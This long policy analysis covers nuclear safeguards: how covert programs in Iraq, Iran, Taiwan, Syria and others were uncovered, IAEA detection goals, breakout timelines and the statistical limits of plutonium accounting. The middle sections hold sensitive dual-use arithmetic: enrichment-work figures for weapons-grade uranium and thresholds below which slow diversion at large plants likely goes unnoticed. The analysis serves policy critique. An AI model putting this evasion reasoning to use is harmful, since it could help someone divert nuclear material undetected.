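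These differences justify treating Iran more harshly, but they do not make the other two states compliant. The Board could have found all three in non-compliance and pressed only Iran. It had done much the same with Romania, in a case involving a tenth of a gram of plutonium, and with Libya in March 2004, referring both to the Security Council for information only. Those cases suggest that such referrals would not discourage other states from admitting undeclared work. Goldschmidt points out that the United States eased its sanctions on Libya the month after the referral, and that Libya sat on the Security Council by 2008.

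The inconsistency also allowed Iran to argue that its own referral in 2006 had no legal basis and contradicted the IAEA's practice. Goldschmidt rejects the legal claim, and the Board had grounds for its finding, but the complaint about practice is harder to dismiss.

Goldschmidt proposed that the Board retroactively find South Korea and Egypt in non-compliance, again only for information, and that in future it treat any special report on a country as a report of non-compliance unless the report explicitly says otherwise. He acknowledged the risk that IAEA staff might then bury awkward findings in the confidential annual report, but called it very low. Within months, he criticized the agency for taking too long to tell the Board about the highly enriched particles in Egypt, and for then reporting them on a single page of that annual report.

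## Who actually uncovered the hidden programs?

In most of these cases, the first lead came from an intelligence service, a defector or a new government, and inspectors supplied the proof later. Inspectors found their own leads mainly where secret work had left traces in places they could already visit. The table adds Taiwan, which sought a secret plutonium plant in the 1970s and again in the 1980s. It gave up in 1988, after one of its senior nuclear scientists had spied for the CIA.

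| Case | Secret work began | First private suspicion | Public exposure | Years hidden | First lead | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1966 | 1966 | 1976, again in 1988 | 10 | American intelligence, later a CIA informant | Joint inspection in 1977, American visit in 1988 |
| Iraq | About 1981 | 1979 | 1991 | 10 | A defector and satellites | Inspectors' photographs and captured papers |
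| North Korea, plutonium | 1989 | 1980s | 1993 | 4 | Inspectors' samples | The same samples, but not for the amount |
| North Korea, enrichment | 1990s | By 2002 | 2002 | Uncertain | American intelligence | North Korea's announcement in 2009, outsiders in 2010 |
| Iran | About 1985 | By 2002 | 2002 | 17 | Probably intelligence services; an exile group went public | Inspectors' samples and Iran's admissions |
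| Libya | 1995 | By 2003 | 2003 | 8 | Surveillance of the Khan network | Libya's disclosure, checked by inspectors |
| Syria, reactor | Before 2007 | By 2007 | 2008 | Uncertain | Israeli and American intelligence | Inspectors' samples and later excavation |
| Syria, reactor fuel | By 2007 | 2008 | 2026 | At least 19 | Surveillance and a new government | Inspectors |
| Romania | 1985 | Late 1980s | 1992 | 7 | A new government | Inspectors |
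| South Korea | 1979 | 1997 | 2004 | 25 | Inspectors' samples and South Korea's own declaration | Inspectors and South Korea's admissions |
| Egypt | 1990 | 2004 | 2005 | 15 | Scientific papers read by IAEA staff | Inspectors |

Nine of the eleven rows have a start date firm enough to count from. Counting Syria's fuel at its minimum, the years from start to exposure were:

*4, 7, 8, 10, 10, 15, 17, 19, 25*

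The programs stayed hidden for 4 to 25 years, with a median of 10. The median depends on debatable start and end dates. Libya's count starts with its centrifuge program, although Libyan scientists had done undeclared experiments in the 1980s, and Taiwan's stops at the first press reports. Changing either date raises the median to about 15. Small experiments could stay hidden for a very long time, as South Korea's did, but Iran also hid a much larger effort for 17 years.

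Suspicion often came long before exposure, but it could be vague. The Wilson Center's *Proliferation Watch* (2013), a collection of declassified American assessments, includes a 1979 memorandum in which analysts found "no hard evidence" that Iraq was intent on a weapon but concluded that it was covertly seeking the ability to make one. In a 1989 estimate, analysts claimed that Iraq's attempts to buy centrifuge parts had been "uncovered and stopped", but German experts were helping Iraq build a working centrifuge at the time. In April 1991, a senior American intelligence official told Congress that knowledge of the program was "good at the strategic level". Two months later, inspectors photographed Iraq's electromagnetic separation equipment on the backs of trucks.

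### Taiwan's two attempts

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. In 1966 Taiwan's ruler, Chiang Kai-shek, started a secret project to lay the technical groundwork for a bomb, according to Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan’s Nuclear History* dates the earliest declassified sign that the US government knew to June 1966. Chiang's science adviser, the physicist Wu Ta-you, talked him out of a 1967 Defense Ministry plan to produce plutonium, but other work continued.

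Taiwan then bought a research reactor from Canada, the same model that India used to make the plutonium for its 1974 test. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes a CIA estimate from November 1972 that the reactor could yield enough plutonium for two weapons a year. The CIA thought Taiwan wanted to be able to build and test a device, but doubted that it would decide to do so. In October 1973 American officials learned that Taiwan was talking to Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant. A visiting American team objected, and the foreign minister assured the team that Taiwan had "definitely dropped" the idea.

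In the summer of 1976, US embassies reported new talks between Taiwan and European suppliers. Rudolf Rometsch, then head of IAEA safeguards, inspected the reactor and related buildings and found reasons to suspect secret reprocessing work. He also told a *Washington Post* reporter that reprocessing might happen there eventually, but the headline was "Taiwan Seen Reprocessing Nuclear Fuel". In September, Taiwan promised to give up all work related to reprocessing.

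The following January, an American team and an IAEA inspector visited the institute that ran the reactor. Burr (2007) reports in *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* that Taiwanese officials had apparently tried to hide an exit port in the reactor's fuel pond, through which workers could have removed used fuel for secret reprocessing. The United States demanded that Taiwan shut down the reactor and redirect its research toward electric power. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo agreed in April. In 1978 another team found signs of a secret enrichment program, and Chiang had to promise again that Taiwan would not develop a weapon.

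The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997) credits the IAEA with a "vital role" in uncovering the activities of the 1970s and says the United States acted on its findings. The cables that Burr published ten years later support only part of this account. The inspections mattered a great deal in 1976 and 1977, but Washington had known about the attempted purchases since 1973.

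The CIA had a source inside the program during the second attempt. Chang Hsien-yi, an army officer and nuclear engineer, had turned down an approach from the agency around 1970, while training at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. He agreed to talk in 1980 and became a regular informant in 1984. By then he was working at Taiwan's Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, where he rose to deputy director. Chang told Cheung that a CIA officer met him every few months in safe houses around Taipei, asked him to confirm other intelligence and had him photograph sensitive documents.

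The CIA took Chang and his family out of Taiwan in January 1988, the month Chiang Ching-kuo died. American officials then visited the institute and found a hot cell, in which Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium. Under American pressure, the new president, Lee Teng-hui, agreed to dismantle the plutonium facility and shut down the reactor. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) recounts that by 24 March the *New York Times* had reported both the secret plant and Chang's role.

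David Albright, who wrote a book on the program, told Cheung that Chang gave Washington evidence Taiwan could not deny. The visit still mattered, because the hot cell was physical evidence that did not depend on Chang's word. Few other countries would have let American teams in so readily, but Taiwan depended on the United States for its security. Chiang had complained in 1978 that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

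### Who found Natanz?

The NCRI, the Iranian exile group that named Natanz and Arak in August 2002, usually gets the credit for discovering them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, thinks it more likely that American intelligence had already tipped off the IAEA. He calls the argument compelling but relies on a single source, a 2006 post by the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis titled "NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz". Former American officials have made a similar claim.

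Those officials had a reason to protect their agencies' reputation, and a claim to have known first is easy to make afterwards. But American intelligence could quite plausibly have noticed a plant with large underground halls, and two separate accounts support the officials' claim. The group probably did not discover Natanz, but it did make the site public. This mattered because the IAEA and Iran could discuss a confidential tip for months without anyone else noticing, whereas a press conference put Iran under immediate pressure to explain.

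Intelligence also seems to have prompted Iran to disclose Fordow in 2009. According to press reports that Baker cites, Iran wrote to the IAEA about the plant only after learning that Western services had found it.

### Why the finder is rarely the prover

In eight of the eleven rows, the first lead came from outside the IAEA. In seven of those eight, the proof came from a different party than the lead. The exception is Taiwan, where the United States both ran the informant and sent the team that found the hot cell.

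Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, attributes this split to what each side can do. Intelligence agencies can look anywhere and use methods that no treaty would allow, so they are better at finding the first signs of a secret site. Inspectors can enter the site with the host government's consent, and other countries regard their findings as more legitimate. Baker compares satellites and spies to a cheap medical test that screens many people but often gives false alarms, and inspections to the more reliable and expensive test that doctors use on those it flags.

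North Korea was an exception to the usual order, because inspectors' samples provided the first evidence that its declaration was false. American satellites had photographed Yongbyon since the 1960s, and by the 1980s analysts knew it had a reactor that could make plutonium for weapons. But satellite images cannot show how many times a reprocessing plant has run. The American pictures of the hidden waste sites came after the samples.

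Intelligence does not always provide the first lead. The source seems to depend on whether the secret work involved a site that inspectors visited. The North Korean plant and the South Korean hot cells were declared sites that inspectors could sample. Egypt had published some of its work. Iraq's plant at Tarmiya, Iran's at Natanz and the Syrian reactor were all in places inspectors had no reason to visit.

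Baker lists North Korea, Iran and Syria as cases in which the IAEA learned of undeclared facilities mainly from intelligence agencies. He is right about North Korea's waste sites but leaves out the samples that made them important. He also concedes that his cases come almost entirely from states without an Additional Protocol. These cases therefore tell us little about what inspectors might find on their own with the wider access they now have in most countries.

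### How intelligence reaches the IAEA

Governments pass intelligence to the IAEA voluntarily. They may show its staff satellite pictures, hand over copies of documents or name a company that has bought suspicious equipment. IAEA analysts compare this with what else they know about the suspected country, and if it still looks credible, they ask that country to explain or to allow a visit.

A false explanation can be useful too, because inspectors can check it. When the IAEA asked Syria why it had bought barite, Syria said it was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals. But according to an IAEA report quoted by Baker, the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration.

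The IAEA has to check tips because they may be wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, even American agencies disagreed about the purpose of the aluminum tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. The Wilson Center documents show that Energy Department experts, who knew enrichment technology well, thought the tubes suited rockets better than centrifuges. The CIA's weapons analysts and the Defense Intelligence Agency were more inclined to think they were for centrifuges. If the IAEA had heard only from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, it would have received a mistaken assessment that they sincerely and confidently believed.

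A government can also mislead without forging anything, by choosing what to hand over and when. In *Intel Inside*, Hibbs (2012) complained that specialists had been reshaping safeguards without explaining the changes to IAEA member states. He also warned that relying on data from other governments could damage the agency's political credibility, according to LobeLog's *IAEA Reliance on Third-Party Data Could Compromise Political Credibility*. The warning followed a press report about an alleged Iranian document supplied by an unnamed country. If the agency cannot say where a document came from, the accused state can call it a forgery, and other governments have no way to judge.

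The government supplying the intelligence also risks exposing its source. The owners of a secret building who see a photograph of its interior will know that someone got in with a camera. Chang was already in the United States when newspapers named him, within about two months of his escape, but an informant who is still at work may have no such protection. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that governments often want to report violations but hold back to protect their sources and methods. They can share intelligence more safely with an international agency that can keep it secret.

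Carnegie and Carson found that after the IAEA improved its protection of intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The first result is expected, but the second is harder to interpret because the IAEA was also gaining other powers from the 1990s, and fewer suspected facilities need not mean fewer real ones. They also acknowledge that this protection gives well-informed governments more influence over the agency while other members see less of the evidence.

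### When governments keep what they know to themselves

Protecting sources is only one reason a government might stay silent about a violation. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson consider a government that detects a violation nobody else has seen. If it can force the violator to stop, it gains by going public, since other countries will help with the punishment and feel reassured. If it cannot, publicity may lead neighbors to decide they need weapons of their own, and other states to conclude that breaking the rules is common and carries little shame.

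Research based on declassified documents found that American leaders obscured violations when they thought a program was irreversible and likely to lead other countries to follow. Otherwise, they shared what they knew. They took a middle course with Taiwan. The United States had enough influence to stop the program there and used it mostly in private, partly because an open dispute could have alarmed China.

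Gilinsky (2013), in *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored*, is much more critical of this kind of silence. Pakistan, which was outside the NPT, was enriching uranium for weapons in the 1980s. He says the US government pretended not to know how much because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. He also argues that Israel stole highly enriched uranium from a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, in the 1960s and that at least four presidents kept the affair quiet. The evidence for the theft is circumstantial and the key CIA documents remain classified, but the Pakistani case is enough to show that when a program is publicly exposed may depend more on politics than on when it was detected.

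### The programs nobody has found

The table leaves out any program that has never come to light, so the median of 10 years applies only to those that have. If two more programs had stayed hidden for over 15 years and were still unknown, the median for all eleven would be 15.

Baker notes that the IAEA missed weapons research in Yugoslavia, an NPT party. Yugoslavia planned to take material from its civilian nuclear sites but canceled the program before doing so. The accounts he cites date from 1997 and 2000, after the country had broken up. Outsiders might never have learned of the program if Yugoslavia had survived and kept its archives closed.

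The chance of missing a program probably depends on what the state is hiding. A large enrichment plant needs suppliers, builders and hundreds of staff, any of whom might talk. A finished stock of material needs very few people. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* estimates that a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of weapons, and that detectors can pick up their radiation from at most about 100 meters away, or less with shielding. It considers a human source the surest way to find such a store. It therefore discusses laws that would require citizens to report violations to an international body and protect those who did, so that a government hiding weapons would have to trust everyone involved indefinitely.

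Even full cooperation leaves some doubt. According to the National Academies, inspectors with South Africa's production records could account for its highly enriched uranium only to within about 25 kg, roughly enough for one bomb. They could not have ruled out a hidden stock of that size from the records alone.

South Africa also shows how long suspicion can last without confirmation. In August 1977, well before South Africa joined the NPT, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told President Jimmy Carter that Soviet satellites had detected preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites photographed the site within days. In 1978 American analysts had "persuasive but circumstantial evidence" of a weapons program, but they still could not tell how far it had progressed. South Africa confirmed the program only in 1993, nearly 16 years after Brezhnev's message.

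### What archives and new governments have revealed

Captured and surrendered evidence has mostly added detail about programs that outsiders already knew about. Examples include Iraq's disclosures after Hussein Kamel's defection and the fuel that Syria's new government showed to inspectors.

The archive that Israel took from Tehran in 2018 likewise identified sites, equipment and activities that the IAEA had not known about. FDD (2019), a Washington research group that favors a hard line on Iran, argues that the archive also disproves the American judgment that Iran halted its weapons program in 2003, and that the work continued in a smaller, more scattered form. This is less of a reversal than it sounds, since the IAEA's 2015 assessment had already dated the last credible signs of weapons work to 2009. The new locations matter more because inspectors could check them.

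Romania's plutonium experiment was closer to a real surprise, because it became known only when the new government reported it, but the amount of plutonium was tiny.

None of these openings has revealed a large program in a country nobody suspected, which is mildly reassuring. But the evidence comes mainly from countries that were already under suspicion or whose governments had fallen. Nobody has searched the archives of a stable state that has never given inspectors or foreign intelligence services a reason to look.

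## How quickly could a state make material for a bomb, and would inspectors notice in time?

A state with declared nuclear plants can try to make bomb material in two ways. In a breakout, it uses its declared plants and stocks for weapons work and accepts that others will see. In a sneakout, it makes the material at secret sites and hopes nobody notices. North Korea broke out in the winter of 2002–2003, when it expelled the inspectors. Iraq's plant at Tarmiya and Syria's reactor were sneakout attempts.

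Inspectors with regular access would probably notice a breakout within days or weeks, but a state that already has highly enriched uranium could finish one almost as fast. A sneakout normally takes years, and outsiders may not notice it for most of that time.

### Why sprint, and why hide?

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) uses the political scientist Vipin Narang's terms for these choices. A "sprinting" state puts speed ahead of secrecy. A "hiding" state thinks it can escape detection and wants to present other governments with a finished arsenal. Many states instead "hedge" by building enrichment or reprocessing plants for civilian use and putting off any decision about a weapon. Hedging does not break the NPT, but it shortens any later breakout.

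Governments can switch strategies, especially if they fear exposure or attack. Iraq did so in August 1990, when it turned from its unfinished secret plants to the crash plan for its declared reactor fuel.

### The IAEA's clock

The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of nuclear material into finished metal parts for a bomb. It calls this the conversion time. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary also sets goals for how soon inspectors should detect the sudden removal of a significant quantity:

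| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Fresh compounds and mixtures of these, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built every plant it needs, practiced with substitute materials, and made and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. They don't include the time needed to move the material or assemble the bomb. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, checked the shortest conversion time, 7–10 days, against the Hiroshima bomb. He worked out from shipping dates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts in nine days or less in July 1945, so he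 accepts the estimate as reasonable.

Inspectors also need statistical targets, because they measure only a sample of the material and no measurement is exact. In the 2001 glossary, the target probability of detecting a given loss through accounting is 90% where the IAEA wants high assurance and 20% where it accepts low assurance. The chance of a false alarm, meaning an apparent loss that never happened, should usually be 5% or less.

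These numbers are planning goals and do not measure how well inspectors perform. The IAEA's advisory group on safeguards proposed the original set in 1977 as provisional guidelines, and the agency accepted them as such. A 90% target covers only material that a state has declared, and the share of cheating that inspectors actually catch can't be calculated without knowing how much goes undetected. According to Cochran, inspections were less frequent than the goals called for because money was short and member states resisted.

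The IAEA may allow itself more time in states for which it has drawn the broader conclusion. Under its state-level concept, it also sets targets for detecting each step on a state's plausible routes to a bomb.

### The arithmetic of enrichment

How long a state needs to enrich uranium depends on its centrifuges and, even more, on the uranium it starts with. An enrichment plant splits its feed into a product with more U-235 and a waste stream, called tails, with less. The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium, so the feed must equal the product plus the tails, both in total uranium and in U-235. If *x* stands for the share of U-235, it follows that:

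*feed = product × (x of product − x of tails) ÷ (x of feed − x of tails)*

The effort comes from a value function, which is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction:

*V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))*

*SWU = product × V(product) + tails × V(tails) − feed × V(feed)*

All the amounts are in kilograms. Suppose a state wants one significant quantity, 25 kg of U-235, in uranium enriched to 90%. That is 27.8 kg of uranium. Starting from natural uranium (0.711% U-235) and leaving tails of 0.3%, it needs about 6,060 kg of feed:

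*27.8 × 1.758 + 6,035 × 5.771 − 6,062 × 4.869 ≈ 5,400 SWU*

If it starts from uranium already at 60% and leaves tails of 20%, it needs only 48.6 kg of feed:

*27.8 × 1.758 + 20.8 × 0.832 − 48.6 × 0.081 ≈ 62 SWU*

The next table shows how long the work would take with centrifuges that each perform 5 SWU a year, like the model Libya ordered. It adds a case that starts from ordinary reactor fuel.

| Feed | Tails | Feed needed | Work | 1,000 centrifuges | 200 centrifuges |
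|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.3% | 6,060 kg | 5,400 SWU | 13 months | 5.4 years |
| Reactor fuel at 4% | 2% | 1,220 kg | 940 SWU | 10 weeks | 11 months |
| Uranium at 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 62 SWU | 4.5 days | 3 weeks |

The last step is short because most of the enrichment work goes into removing U-238 at the beginning. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of U-238 for every atom of U-235, while uranium enriched to 60% has only two atoms of U-238 for every three of U-235. Producing the 48.6 kg of 60% feed from natural uranium would have taken about 6,100 SWU, so a state with that feed has already done 99% of the work.

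A state in a hurry would also leave a lot of U-235 in the tails, as in the 60% case, because this saves time, though it wastes uranium.

These best-case times assume that engineers have connected the centrifuges suitably and that the machines run without breaking down. But Marvin Miller, an MIT specialist whom Cochran quotes, estimated that a centrifuge plant needs only hours to reach full production after the changeover. The older gaseous diffusion plants needed months.

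### Ten significant quantities, but no bomb yet

Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium at up to 60% counts as more than ten significant quantities because the 25 kg threshold applies to the U-235 in all uranium enriched to 20% or more:

*440.9 kg × 0.6 ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities*

If Iran enriched the whole stock to 90% and left some of the U-235 in 20% tails, it would get about nine batches of 25 kg. That would take roughly 560 SWU, or six weeks with 1,000 of the centrifuges in the table.

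Each of those batches would still have to be made into a weapon. Centrifuges produce uranium hexafluoride, so chemists would have to convert it into metal and machinists would have to shape the metal. The conversion time of one to three weeks holds only if they have practiced. The state would also need working explosives, electronics and a neutron source, and a way to deliver the finished bomb, which Iraq still lacked in early 1991.

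But this later work is harder to detect. Allison and Herzog point out that a state can assemble weapons in small laboratories, whereas enrichment and reprocessing tend to need large buildings or leave traces. Monitoring therefore concentrates on the material. Inspectors have little chance of following the rest of the work once a state has enough material and moves it out of their sight.

### How much plutonium could go missing?

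A state might also take material from a declared plant so slowly that the plant's accounts hardly change. This is most worrying at large reprocessing plants, where plutonium flows through pipes and tanks as a liquid. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which contains about 8 tonnes of plutonium. The IAEA expects the plutonium accounts of such a plant to have a standard error (the typical size of a discrepancy when nothing has been taken) of about 1%. For 8 tonnes, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

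To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors can raise an alarm only when the shortfall exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg. A real loss of 132 kg would set off that alarm only half the time, because measurement errors can mask a loss as easily as exaggerate it. To have a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

*(1.645 + 1.645) × 1% × 8,000 kg ≈ 263 kg*

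That is about 33 significant quantities. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the same formula and quotes Miller's 1990 estimate of 246 kg for Rokkasho.

By the same reasoning, if somebody took just 8 kg in a year, the probability of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% when nothing is missing. Inspectors could lower the threshold, but to be 95% sure of catching an 8 kg loss, they would have to accept a false alarm in about 94% of years when nothing was missing. Better instruments would help, but not enough. Shirley Johnson, who had headed the IAEA's Rokkasho safeguards project, acknowledged in 2006 that accounting would fall far short of the 8 kg goal even with an error of 0.7% or 0.8%.

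Accidents have shown how long missing material can go unnoticed. Alan Kuperman, David Sokolow and Lyman collected several cases in Sokolski's essay collection *Nuclear Weapons Materials Gone Missing* (2014). At Britain's THORP reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. Nobody spotted a sign of the loss for eight months, and finding the leak took another month. The plant was under the European safeguards agency, Euratom, which had the same one-month detection goal as the IAEA. The accounting staff noticed the loss before the safety staff did because several of the plant's leak detectors were not working.

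At a Japanese fuel plant at Tokai, the plutonium unaccounted for had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. Much of it was powder stuck inside the sealed cabinets where staff handled the material, but the instruments that measured this powder had an error of about 15%. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the cabinets open, and the operator resisted until an American advocacy group made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment. By November 1996 it had reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kg, which could still be more than a significant quantity.

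The IAEA has never accused Japan of diverting plutonium, and nobody stole any at THORP. Long-standing critics of reprocessing chose these cases because they were failures, so they do not show how often accounting goes wrong. They do show that an honest operator with good equipment can take years to explain a discrepancy that inspectors are supposed to resolve in weeks. Ryan Snyder, who reviewed the chapter for the same volume, adds that human failings probably contributed alongside technical limits.

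### Cameras, seals and more frequent counts

A thief also has to get the plutonium out of the building. Some reprocessing plants have cameras over the pools where spent fuel arrives and seals on the tanks that hold plutonium solution. They can reveal a removal far too small to show up in the accounts, but a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps for them to cover. The 2001 glossary gives target probabilities of detection only for accounting, so it is hard to say how much protection the cameras and seals add.

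Counting more often also helps, because less plutonium passes through the plant between counts. If the error stays at 1% of what passes through, the smallest loss that inspectors can expect to catch shrinks in proportion:

| Time between counts | Plutonium handled | Loss with a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8,000 kg | 263 kg |
| 1 month | 667 kg | 22 kg |
| 1 week | 154 kg | 5 kg |

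A weekly count could therefore catch the sudden loss of a significant quantity, as Miller also found. But a full stocktake at a large plant takes about a week, including cleaning out the equipment, so a plant that did one every week would never run. The alternative is near-real-time accounting, in which instruments estimate the material in the pipes and tanks while work continues. These estimates are less exact than a full stocktake, and one system at Rokkasho had a total error of 6%.

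Frequent counts are also much better at catching a sudden theft than a slow one. Somebody who takes 8 kg over a year needs to take only about 150 grams a week, far below the 5 kg that a weekly count can detect. Inspectors can add up the weekly differences to look for a trend, but some of the errors add up too. With 52 tests a year and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, inspectors would have to investigate two or three false alarms annually. Johnson therefore recommended adding random inspections at short notice, which make it harder for an operator to know when it is safe to move material.

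### How much warning would governments get?

In 2012 most of Iran's enriched uranium was at about 4%, with some at 20%. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the main plant at Natanz would need at least two to four months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Inspectors were visiting about every two weeks (Kuperman et al.), so governments could have expected at least several weeks to react.

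That margin nearly disappears for a state with uranium at 60%. Enrichment with 1,000 of the centrifuges described above would take four or five days, and making metal parts another one to three weeks, so the whole job might take 12 to 26 days. If the state began just after a fortnightly visit, it could have its weapons-grade uranium before the inspectors returned. Daily visits or instruments that report continuously would reveal the enrichment much sooner. But they work only while the state allows them, and no inspector has seen Iran's highly enriched stock since June 2025.

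Prompt detection would still leave governments only days or weeks to act. The IAEA has to check what happened and report it, the Board has to meet, and the Security Council has to agree on a response. The Board took more than two years to report Iran to the Security Council the first time. A breakout using uranium already enriched to 60% would be over long before such a process finished, so only governments that had already decided how to respond could stop it. Having more time does not guarantee success either. Governments knew at once that North Korea had expelled the inspectors in 2002, but it still tested a bomb almost four years later.

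A sneakout gives outsiders far more time, provided they find out about it. Starting from nothing, a state needs about six tonnes of undeclared uranium for its first significant quantity, perhaps a thousand centrifuges, somewhere to put them, and staff who will keep quiet. Iraq's centrifuge group expected to take seven years to open a plant of that size. But the plant can be small. Miller estimated that centrifuges with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year would take up about 500 square meters and use less than 100 kilowatts.

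The hardest case to catch may combine the two routes. If a state secretly moved about 1.2 tonnes of reactor-grade uranium from a declared site to a hidden plant, it would need less than a fifth of the enrichment work required to start from natural uranium. A thousand hidden centrifuges could finish that work in ten weeks, whereas inspectors aim to detect the diversion of low-enriched uranium within a year. Miller also warned that inspectors could not verify the true capacity of a declared enrichment plant. An operator could bring in unreported natural uranium between visits, enrich it to reactor grade and remove it, and the official accounts would still balance.

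Plutonium offers a similar shortcut. Cochran describes an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study of a crude reprocessing plant that a state could have running four to six months after starting construction. The plant would produce its first 10 kg of plutonium about a week later. A state with ordinary power reactors could build such a plant in secret and seize its declared spent fuel only when the plant was ready. The world would notice the missing fuel quickly, but by then the state would have finished most of its preparation.

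### Are the goals too lax?

Cochran, a physicist with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, criticizes the IAEA's detection goals. His simplest complaint is that the agency gives itself a month to notice missing plutonium or uranium metal that a state could turn into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. Both figures are the agency's own, and they mean that a state could finish about three weeks before inspectors were due to notice.

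Cochran also considers the significant quantities far too large and would cut the thresholds for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth. Leonard Weiss, writing in Sokolski's volume, likewise calls them obsolete, since nuclear-armed states have built weapons with much less material. The thresholds are higher partly because they allow for processing losses. Cochran's own estimates also weaken the case for so deep a cut. He estimates that an expert designer who accepts a small, one-kiloton explosion would need 1 kg of plutonium or 2.5 kg of highly enriched uranium. A beginner who wants 20 kilotons, somewhat more than the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, would need about 6 kg or 16 kg. Allowing for waste, those amounts are not very far from the IAEA's 8 kg and 25 kg.

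His objection to the threshold for low-enriched uranium is stronger. A state can hold 75 kg of U-235 in uranium enriched to just below 20% before it reaches one significant quantity. Further enrichment would turn that into about 80 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which is three significant quantities by the IAEA's own measure.

Lyman questioned whether the IAEA was being honest about what accounting can do. The agency once had a separate, looser standard for large plants, based on what the instruments could detect, but it dropped the term for it in 1991. Some people took this as a sign of stricter standards, but Lyman suspected that it also hid embarrassing results. He wanted inspectors to accept more false alarms in return for a better chance of catching a theft, as airports did after September 11, 2001. That would help slightly. But by the earlier figures, a lower threshold alone would produce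 an alarm nearly every year at a plant of Rokkasho's size, and operators might start to ignore the alarms.

One reply to the critics is that stolen material is of little use without a hidden plant to process it. The IAEA relies on this reasoning when it relaxes inspections in states where it has found no sign of undeclared work. For all other states, it bases its standard goals on the pessimistic assumption that such a plant already exists. Kuperman and his co-authors doubt that the agency can find every hidden plant. The record of Iraq, Iran and Syria supports their doubt, at least for states without an Additional Protocol.

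A more basic reply is that safeguards were never meant to stop a determined state by themselves. Carlson and colleagues quote a November 1945 declaration in which the American, British and Canadian leaders said so.

Cochran accepts the limit but concludes that states without nuclear weapons should be barred from having enrichment or reprocessing plants at all, because even if inspectors met every goal, diplomats would not have time to stop a state from finishing a weapon. Kuperman and his co-authors go less far, opposing only new or larger plants until safeguards can meet their goals. Either policy would lengthen the warning time more than any new instrument could. But Article IV of the NPT protects peaceful nuclear work, and countries such as Japan and Brazil have already built these plants under safeguards.

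## Did secret nuclear work pay off for the states that tried it?

Secret nuclear work did not pay off for most of the states that tried it. Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya, Syria and Taiwan all worked in secret on nuclear weapons or on ways to make the material for them, but only North Korea built a bomb. It held its first test in 2006, more than three years after announcing its withdrawal from the NPT.

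A program can pay off in other ways, though. A ruler can trade it for fuel, money or an end to sanctions, or may become harder to attack because of it. Any gain in safety is the hardest to judge, because that means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the secret work.

| State | Weapon | Concessions won | Safer than with restraint? | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | No | None | No | At least $3 billion, long UN sanctions, air strikes, invasion in 2003 |
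| North Korea | Yes | Fuel oil, a promise of two reactors, talks with Washington | Its rulers, probably | UN sanctions since 2006, isolation |
| Iran | No | Sanctions relief from 2016 to 2018 | No | Sanctions, strikes in 2025, war in 2026 |
| Libya | No | An end to American sanctions | Unclear | About $100 million or more |
| Syria | No | None for Assad | No | A nearly finished reactor |
| Taiwan | No | None known | No | Its research reactor and plutonium facility |

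One state in six got the weapon, three won concessions, and probably only one gave its rulers more safety.

The concessions were worth less than they look. Libya and Iran mainly got relief from penalties, and Iran had incurred many of its penalties because of its nuclear program. North Korea did better. According to Peh and Park, the 1994 Agreed Framework offered it oil, reactors, a security guarantee, sanctions relief and diplomatic ties. The reactors were never finished. Gilinsky counts the postponement of inspections as another concession because it shielded North Korea from any penalty for its violation. He says American diplomats feared that North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT would spoil a 1995 conference where they hoped to make the treaty permanent.

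The benefits did not last either. The Agreed Framework held for eight years. Iran had a little over two years of sanctions relief before the United States left the 2015 deal. NATO's air campaign in Libya began just over seven years after Gaddafi gave up his program.

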